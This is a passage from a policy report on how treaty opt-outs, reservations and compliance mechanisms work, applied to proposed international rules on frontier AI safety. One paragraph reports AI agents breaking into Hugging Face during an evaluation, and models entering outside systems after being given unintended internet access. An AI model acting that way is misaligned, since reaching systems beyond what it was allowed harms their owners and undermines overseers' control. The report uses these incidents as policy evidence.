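The countries a rule mainly targets are not always the largest members of the regime. One small country that hides an outbreak can endanger all the others. An opt-out by a major participant does not always weaken protection either. The EU took many of its flights out of ICAO's carbon offsetting scheme but put a tougher carbon price on them.

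### Do easy rules explain good compliance?

In the early 1990s, scholars including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administrations and unexpected social or economic change. They proposed technical help, transparency and better ways of settling disputes.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but doubted what it proved. They compared states to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by three-quarters and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. States choose which treaties to make, so they may mostly agree to things they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have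 done without it.

Downs and colleagues first made the argument with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. Each gains if both cut tariffs, but gains more if only the other side does. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for a number of periods. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating:

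- A 5% cut is stable if cheating brings two periods of punishment.
- A cut of 37.19% is the largest that even permanent punishment can support.

The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much the countries value future gains. The general result is that deeper agreements need stronger punishments.

Downs and colleagues then looked at the arms agreements the United States had made since 1945 and found that few required much. The SALT II treaty of 1979, for instance, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Treaties from the end of the Cold War cut weapons sharply with little provision for enforcement, which seems to contradict their argument. They replied that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons the Soviet Union would have kept without the treaties.

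Their most useful case for this report is oil pollution from tankers. Until 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged several times the limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so that it would not mix with oil, and let ports detain any tanker that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Almost all tankers complied, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry.

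This supports the pattern about access, but the new rule also changed what inspectors could see. They can find a ballast tank in port far more easily than they can detect a discharge at night in mid-ocean. It is therefore impossible to tell from the tanker case how much of the improvement came from the penalty alone, and Downs and colleagues agreed that transparency was critical. They chose their cases as counterexamples to the rival theory and did not suggest that the cases were typical. They also conceded that new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

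That warning applies to several of the seven cases. The near-complete reporting under ICAO's offsetting scheme, for instance, tested only the easy part of the rule. Few governments entered reservations to the International Health Regulations, but many later ignored the limits on travel measures when those limits became inconvenient. A regime may have few formal deviations because everybody supports its rule, or because the rule demands little of anyone.

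Depth also differs between members. Complying with the whaling moratorium required no change from the many countries that voted for it without having a whaling industry, but it required Norway to close its industry. An average compliance rate across all members would have been very high without showing whether the countries that had to change did so.

### Must a wider agreement be a weaker one?

Downs and colleagues suggested that a regime might set stricter rules if it admitted only states that would rarely need to break them. A familiar argument in debates about European integration is similar: if reluctant countries join, the others have to settle for less integration.

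Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this depends on a hidden assumption, namely that every member must adopt the same policy. The article tests the assumption with a formal bargaining model rather than a data set. Each state *i* chooses a level xᵢ of some harmful activity, such as pollution, and has a preferred level zᵢ for itself. It would like everyone else's level to be zero. Its satisfaction is:

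Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − (the sum of every other state's xⱼ²)

One state proposes a level for each member, and the agreement takes effect only if every invited state accepts. In Gilligan's example, four states each prefer to emit 1 unit of pollution, and a reluctant fifth prefers 2.

| | No agreement | Without the reluctant state | With all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that makes the proposal | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
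| Each of the other three keen states | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

When the reluctant state joins, it pollutes less and most of the others also cut more, because they gain so much from its participation that they will accept stricter limits to secure it. But if all five had to adopt a common pollution level, that level would be a weighted average of what each wanted. The reluctant state would raise it, and the trade-off would return.

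This is harder in practice than in the model. In the model, the reluctant state would rather stay out and benefit from the others' cuts, and it joins only because no agreement is possible without it. Gilligan acknowledges that this assumption is a limitation, since most real treaties take effect without some of the relevant states. The bargain also requires the biggest polluter to cut by a third while three smaller ones cut by 89%, and voters in those three countries might well refuse.

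Even the historical evidence is open to dispute. Gilligan cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It began with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption, and nobody seems to have worried that wide membership would weaken it. But Downs and colleagues had earlier used the same treaty as an example of a shallow agreement, citing research that polluters were already prepared to make the cuts. Governments later tightened the protocol until it phased out most of these chemicals, so this criticism fits the original text better than the later versions.

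Two later articles suggest there is no single answer. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that depth has several dimensions, so framing the issue as a choice between depth and participation is too simple. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups of states make shallower trade agreements at first, but they expect no such effect in follow-up agreements.

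Gilligan's distinction explains some of the differences between the seven cases. Jack mackerel quotas can vary by country as long as they add up to no more than the total catch limit. Two aircraft approaching each other over the Atlantic need the same rule about which way to turn, so ICAO allows no differences there. Codex has to choose a single residue limit for all countries, which helps explain why members split almost evenly over growth drugs.

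### What treaties allow and what states use

Flexibility is normal in international law. Koremenos (2016) studied 234 agreements, chosen at random from those registered with the UN in economics, the environment, human rights and security. The chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* reports that 19% had an escape clause, which lets a state suspend some duties for a time, and 70% had a withdrawal clause. Only 13 agreements had no escape clause, withdrawal clause or end date. The book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, explains that one set of researchers recorded what each treaty said and another recorded the problem it was meant to solve, so that neither judgement would influence the other.

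States had attached reservations to 32% of the human rights agreements by the time they took effect, but to only 1% of the economic ones. The economic agreements were still flexible, because over 80% of them had an end date. Counting only reservations would miss most of the flexibility.

Koremenos argues that such clauses do more than soften a treaty, because many come with conditions that make them harder to abuse, such as a notice period before withdrawal or required approval before a state can use an escape clause. The South Pacific fishing treaty fits this description well, but the whaling convention does not. The sample covers only the text of treaties, however, and a well-drafted condition may have little effect in practice.

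*Flexibility in International Agreements*, by the law professor Helfer, reviews evidence on how states use their options. Using records from several international organisations, Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004. The withdrawals came from 191 treaties (3.5% of the total), an average of about eight each. The withdrawal rate stayed level or fell slightly over the last 50 years of the period.

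The number of these withdrawals is a poor measure of how well a regime is working, because not all of them meant that cooperation had failed. Some states left in protest or to gain bargaining power, as the United States did when it quit the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and later returned. Others left an old treaty because they had joined its replacement.

Escape clauses did not always work as their drafters intended. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, a country could temporarily raise trade barriers if imports seriously injured its producers, but it was supposed to compensate the exporting countries or face retaliation. Governments used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, while compensation and retaliation gradually came to matter little. Governments also pressed exporting countries to limit their sales "voluntarily", and these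 informal deals often outnumbered uses of the clause.

Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency if they notify the other parties. According to Helfer, a study of such suspensions from 1976 to 2007 found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use them. A second study found that autocracies violated more rights during declared emergencies, but found no such increase in democracies. Helfer concludes that these clauses "matter least where they are needed most". ICAO's filing system has a similar weakness, since the authorities least able to supervise their airlines are often the least able to identify and report differences from ICAO standards.

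Koremenos and Helfer differ on whether one kind of flexibility can replace another. Koremenos holds that each kind solves a different problem, while Helfer sees governments trading them off to reach an acceptable overall level of risk. The whaling cases support Helfer, at least when a government is determined, because Japan and Iceland each found another route when one closed.

### Banning reservations: the Chemical Weapons Convention

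Negotiators can forbid reservations to avoid the trouble opt-outs cause, but still let states choose some of their obligations. The International Labour Organization's nearly 200 conventions permit no reservations, but Helfer notes that many offer other choices. Some let a state exclude certain industries or types of worker, and others allow ratification in parts.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bars reservations to its articles. Its parties may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and international inspectors check their facilities. A party that suspects another country of a violation can request a "challenge inspection" of a site there.

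The United States ratified the convention in April 1997. The following year, Congress passed a law that limits inspections in three ways:

- The president may refuse an inspection of any American facility if it may threaten national security, under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.
- If a site's owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.
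- Nobody may send samples from an inspection to a laboratory outside the United States, under the same title of the U.S. Code.

The warrant rule is the easiest to defend, because the convention itself allows for constitutional limits on searches. The president's power to refuse inspections is much harder to reconcile with a treaty that depends on them. If a president blocked an inspection that the convention required, the United States could not cite its own law as an excuse. The restriction on samples matters because independent analysis abroad is a check on the inspected country. If every party copied the restriction, a government suspected of cheating could insist that only laboratories on its own soil test the evidence.

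These provisions could have much the same effect as a reservation, but without the procedure that lets other parties object. The law is at least public, so other governments know about it. The exceptions weakened the means of checking the ban more than the ban itself, and the damage seems to have been limited. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023.

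### Grading without a treaty: the Basel standards

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. Its members, by contrast, need no legal opt-out, because no treaty makes the standards binding. The committee compares each member's rules with the standards and publishes one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

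In December 2014 the committee gave the EU an overall grade of "materially non-compliant". According to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014), eight of the 14 parts of the EU's rules were compliant and four were largely compliant. The two failures were:

- **Banks' own risk models (materially non-compliant).** The main concern was how the rules treated loans to companies and governments.
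- **Risk on derivatives (non-compliant).** The EU exempted certain derivatives from a charge that covers losses when the other party to a contract becomes less creditworthy.

Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* pointed out that every other jurisdiction reviewed by then had passed. The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) argued that the EU had been more ambitious in another respect, because it applied the rules to all of its 8,000 banks, although the committee had designed them for large international ones. The EU's rules were thus broader in coverage but laxer in some of their content, which a single overall grade could not show.

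The grades carry no penalty, but unlike ICAO's notices of difference, they give outsiders an independent judgement of how much each deviation matters. The Basel Committee reported that many members had already amended their rules in response to its reviews. However, it assessed only the written rules, not how supervisors applied them or whether particular banks had enough capital, so a member could earn a good grade and still supervise its banks badly.

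The EU has since moved closer to the standards in one of the two areas where it failed. A regulation adopted in 2024, most of which has applied since January 2025, limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Once the limit is fully phased in, the requirement cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. But the EU kept the derivatives exemption that had earned the lowest grade. The limit on models came from an international standard that the committee agreed in 2017, so the EU might have adopted it even without the bad grade.

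## Applying the mechanisms to frontier AI safety requirements

Several proposals for governing frontier AI borrow from the regimes for aviation, shipping and finance. They differ mainly in whether a country that falls short of the common standard would lose trade, access to the best models or only its reputation.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO). They base it on ICAO, IMO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The IAIO would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would need laws that meet a common minimum and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, the country would have to require licences for:

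- developing and releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations
- companies that train models above a set amount of computing power
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Governments usually hope that others will take on the burden of punishing an offender, but under this condition, a government that stopped enforcing the bans would risk losing its own certification.

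The condition also makes the scheme more fragile. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left, others might follow until the scheme weakened or collapsed. The condition would also make the scheme harder to launch, although Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start it and use their trade rules to draw in the rest.

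Secrecy is another difficulty. The IAIO would need to understand how developers build frontier models, but some governments might join to learn their rivals' methods. Trager and colleagues would therefore have home regulators inspect the leading companies. If a safety standard depended on a secret, a government could recommend the standard without explaining it. They admit that an unexplained recommendation would be less persuasive. Other countries would also have to rely on the home regulator's account, as foreign aviation authorities did with the 737 MAX.

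Belfield's (2024) proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies more heavily on chips. Only countries with a certified regulatory system would be able to import the most advanced ones. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But a chip ban has little effect on a country that already has enough chips. It is also less effective at preventing people from using a finished model than from training one, because using a model takes far less computing power.

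### Altman's US-led forum

On 1 July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international forum led by the United States. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman modelled the proposal on aviation safety, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

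The United States had just shown that it could withhold access. In June, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access led Anthropic to briefly withdraw two models.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that a standard "is only a suggestion" if compliance is voluntary. It recommends giving governments and civil society a role and enforcing the resulting standards the way national regulators enforce the Basel banking rules. Basel is a weaker precedent than this suggests, because the EU still has the derivatives exemption for which it received the lowest grade in 2014.

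China might also refuse to let its main rival lead the forum. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) raised this doubt in September. In May, OpenAI had backed a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In September, it proposed that safety institutes around the world help set standards through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address*. That would spread the technical work across institutes, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had restricted foreign access to American models three months earlier.

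### Huang's claim about Article 38

Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, is more optimistic in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Huang attributes the near-universal adoption of ICAO's standards to Article 38 of the Chicago Convention rather than to sanctions, arguing that the article's duty to notify differences "generated a compliance culture sustained by peer visibility".

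ICAO's record is hard to reconcile with this. After more than six decades under Article 38, ICAO still found the reporting of differences far from satisfactory, and Thailand's reforms followed a threat to its market access. Publicity may still help officials who already want to comply, because it gives them something to show their ministers.

As well as publicity, Huang proposes a treaty organisation that could set binding standards and monitor compliance, and concedes that expert bodies "can recommend but cannot compel". The organisation would have the same name as the WAICO founded in Shanghai eight days before the article, which apparently cannot bind its members.

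### What sets frontier AI apart

A few countries host most of the leading developers. Belfield expects international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies. This would make monitoring easier, since a regime would not have to track 193 national authorities as ICAO does. But an opt-out by one of those countries could exempt a large share of the world's frontier models, much as three governments' objections covered most of the whale catch.

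It also changes who has leverage. A small country's airline needs permission to land in New York or Frankfurt, so the United States and Europe can insist on the minimum standard. With AI, the countries that most need to be bound by a rule also supply the models that other countries want. An importing country that refuses an American model may hurt its own companies more than the developer.

AI development is also harder for outsiders to inspect than an aircraft, because developers train models inside data centres with little outside visibility. They can also use the models there long before selling them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a system that can do some research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A market-access condition would not cover such a system if the company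 never sold it.

Models can also do harm before customers use them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. That summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside systems in several tests after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. A rule that required more testing without specifying how to isolate the models could make such accidents more common.

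Import controls also fail once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can copy them across a border without going through customs. Even when the weights are not published, the country at risk may have no dealings with the developer. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) points out that someone in one country could misuse a model developed in another to harm people in a third.

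Finally, AI rules go out of date quickly. Many proposals cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and training a model to a certain level of ability takes 5 × 10²⁵. If better algorithms make training ten times as efficient, a developer can reach the same level with 5 × 10²⁴ and stay below the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a recommendation to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

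### Five requirements and four routes

No regime has yet applied these routes to frontier AI requirements, so the effects in the table and the judgements about them below are inferences from the older regimes.

| Requirement | Notified difference | Reservation | Claimed equivalence | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Warns other countries to test the state's models themselves or refuse them | Frees the state from testing, while others gain nothing from a matching right | May let in a better test or a weaker one | One regulator's approval opens every market |
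| Incident reporting | Shows that the state will withhold some incidents, but not which | Would probably exclude military and intelligence systems | A private report to one government might replace a report to all | Others accept the home regulator's rating of an incident, even if it is too low |
| Protection of weights | Shows thieves where to look, if public | Leaves a weak point from which anyone might steal a model | Works if reviewers can test the defences | Lets companies store models in any approved country |
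| Ability to shut a model down | Warns others to prepare their own ways to cut the model off | Leaves others unable to stop copies running in that state | May cover the developer's servers but miss other copies | Others rely on the home regulator's finding that shutdown works |
| Independent assessment | Lets others give less weight to the state's results | Removes a check on the other four requirements | Depends on how independent the assessor is | Avoids repeated work but spreads any mistake |

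Mutual recognition works best when a test has a clear result, as a headlamp test does. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a model as safe. Governments should therefore be more willing to share the results of pre-release tests than to promise to accept each other's approvals.

Other countries may have no American approval to accept. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules would have CAISI test the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but not "approve or block deployments", as quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* by thezvi. Another country could use CAISI's findings, but would have to decide for itself whether the model was safe enough to sell.

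**Incident reporting.** *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. If a standard required incident reporting, many governments would have to notify a difference simply because they had no system yet. Help and a deadline would suit them better than a penalty.

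In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents" and the Chinese government called them "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI, so the two terms probably mean the same thing, but the channel will also need a definition of "incident". Curi reported that OpenAI has proposed a shared classification that would cover both tests and real-world use.

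A channel between two governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not warn a third country whose hospitals run the same model, so it should not count as equivalent to a report to all members. Trade penalties could also discourage reporting, as travel bans can with disease outbreaks. If the IAIO withdrew a country's certificate after an honest report, other governments might not report their own problems. It would be safer to penalise concealment and failure to fix the problem instead.

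**Protection of weights.** Belfield describes five security levels developed by RAND, an American research organisation. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees, while the highest levels are meant for attacks by governments. By Belfield's account, no company met level 3 in September 2024. If five countries store copies of a model and only four reach level 5, a thief will target the country that does not.

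Protecting models from theft is the closest of the five requirements to a pure weakest-link problem, so opt-outs would do particular damage. Any notice of a shortfall should go only to the other regulators, with a short deadline for repair. Claims of equivalence could be useful, because two data centres can reach the same level of security with different equipment, and professional hackers can test both. Suspending recognition after a theft could not retrieve the stolen model, though it would protect the next one.

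**Ability to shut a model down.** The World Internet Conference report recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers keep the ability to let humans take over, reduce the model's functions, return to an earlier version and shut the model down completely. If a customer holds another copy, the model keeps running after the developer cuts off its own servers. A developer might still claim that cutting them off is equivalent to shutting the model down. That claim resembles the case for ships' scrubbers, which met a test for air pollution but polluted the sea.

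A country that hosts a foreign company's servers should therefore be able to order a shutdown without waiting for the company's home regulator, just as Canada closed its airspace to the MAX without waiting for the FAA. Regular drills would be better evidence of this ability than a written plan.

A reservation to the independent assessment requirement would weaken the other requirements, because other governments would have to take the developer's word that it had met them. Equivalence claims are also a risk, since a government might accept a separate team inside the company as equivalent to an independent assessor. The FAA's experience with delegating certification work to Boeing employees is a reason to reject such claims.

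The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, offers a partial precedent. Trager and colleagues explain that its testing bodies review each other's work and that countries are not allowed to repeat those bodies' tests. For frontier AI, the peer reviews are worth copying, but a ban on repeat tests would be premature while good laboratories can still get different results from the same model.

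### Could a notice arrive in time?

Suppose that a common testing rule begins to apply on 1 January 2027 and one government exempts its developers that day. ICAO at times took an average of 22 months after a rule began to apply to publish states' differences. Finke cites estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. With those figures, events would run as follows:

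| Date | What could have happened |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2027 | A company in the exempt country finishes a data centre it began on 1 January |
| 1 August 2027 | Chinese models match the American models of 1 January, if the gap has not changed |
| 1 November 2028 | Other governments read about the exemption |

By then, the company could have built five such data centres one after another. Even ICAO's shortest delay in those cases, eight months, would be longer than the American lead.

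ICAO's delays came from printing and translating notices from many members. A frontier AI regime with a handful of developer countries could send a notice to everyone within a day, so it need not repeat those delays if it is designed well. Deciding how to respond to a notice is harder, but the South Pacific fishing panels suggest that this can also be done quickly. Each panel that heard a Russian objection ruled within 45 days of its formation. Changing the rules can take much longer. Shipping amendments need 18 to 24 months even with tacit acceptance, so a computing threshold adopted that way could be out of date before it took effect.

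### Finke's four-month exit

The same construction times shape Finke's proposal for leaving an agreement. Finke imagines a five-year agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap the computing power used to train a model. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

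A party could leave earlier only because of extraordinary events, and would have to give four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to train a model at the cap and begins building a data centre. The parties would need time to stay ahead of it. Construction at the fastest speed so far would take about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the parties bound by the cap while the outsider caught up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre would take 12 months, leaving the parties eight months after the notice expired.

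Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements Finke compares it with. It protects the parties better against an outsider than against each other. If the agreement limited only training, a party could start building on the day it gave notice and have the data centre ready when its obligations ended. Remaining parties that also had to build would finish at about the same time only if they reacted at once.

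Finke rates a clause on extraordinary events as good for sovereignty but poor for accuracy and verification, because a government can invoke it while the danger from AI remains. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

### Four ways to design the deviations

Negotiators could limit deviations without banning all of them. The assessments in this table are again inferences from the earlier cases.

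| Design | Closest precedent | Advantage for frontier AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A core without opt-outs | ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas | No party can exempt itself from the most important protections | Governments may refuse to join, or may agree only to a vague core |
| Differences that need reasons and expire | OSPAR's postponements of its scrubber ban | An exemption cannot continue through neglect | Renewal may become routine |
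| Equivalence judged by reviewers | Review panels for South Pacific fisheries | Developers can use new methods without judging their own case | Reviewers may need trade secrets |
| Recognition that a country can suspend | The transatlantic aviation agreement | Importers can act on a new danger | Suspension cannot recall downloaded weights |

The core should be short. Protecting the weights of the most dangerous models and reporting serious incidents are good candidates for it, because one country's failure can endanger all the others and neither requires everyone to use the same safety test. The core's scope matters as much as the ban on opt-outs. The IAIO, for example, would cover only civilian AI, so a government might escape its rules by placing a company's project under military control.

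Exemptions with expiry dates would suit countries that need time to build a regulator. For example, a country without qualified testers could get a six-month exemption from independent assessment. When the exemption expired, the country would have to report whom it had hired or ask a foreign institute to do the work. If it did neither, the full rule would apply. Under ICAO's system, by contrast, a state can keep a difference indefinitely.

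Reviewers would be most useful for assessing testing methods, which change quickly. They would have to protect what they learned. Trager and colleagues point to the IAEA, which shares intelligence from its members with only a few staff, makes them sign confidentiality agreements and punishes leaks. If a government still withholds a secret from the reviewers, they should reject its claim of equivalence, because the state that wants to depart from the rule bears the burden of proof.

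Suspension works for a model that customers use over the internet, because a government can order the service to stop. It needs a safeguard against protectionism, such as requiring the government to publish its evidence within 15 days. Weights that anyone can download cannot be recalled, so the decision has to come before release. A regime could require more than one country's testing institute to examine a dangerous model before its developer published the weights, although this would be slower than ordinary mutual recognition.

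### Would strict terms keep the United States or China out?

In September 2026, Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He also said the country was well ahead of China and would stay there. A government that thinks this way will see a strict common rule as a threat to its lead.

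China has different reasons for caution. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls for making cooperation harder. The report does not state official policy, but many of its contributors come from Chinese companies and universities. They could see a regime that denied chips to uncertified countries as the existing American controls under a new name.

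If either country stayed out, the agreement would miss many of the developers it was meant to cover, and its members would worry about falling behind. This is the best argument for generous opt-outs. A weak agreement that included both countries could at least give them a place to exchange warnings, and governments could tighten it later, as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

But an opt-out broad enough to satisfy the US or Chinese government might exempt the very companies whose models matter most. To avoid choosing between wide membership and strict rules, Trager and colleagues suggest one set of standards for all countries and stricter ones for a smaller group of allies. The smaller group would have much less leverage without the United States, although American developers also want customers in Europe and Asia.

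Congress could also change American policy. It had not passed a federal AI framework by September 2026, when OpenAI urged it to require testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). If Congress did so, joining an international agreement with the same requirements would require few further changes from the United States. The agreement would add little to American safety at first, but it could require a later government that wanted to relax those rules to notify other countries and explain why.
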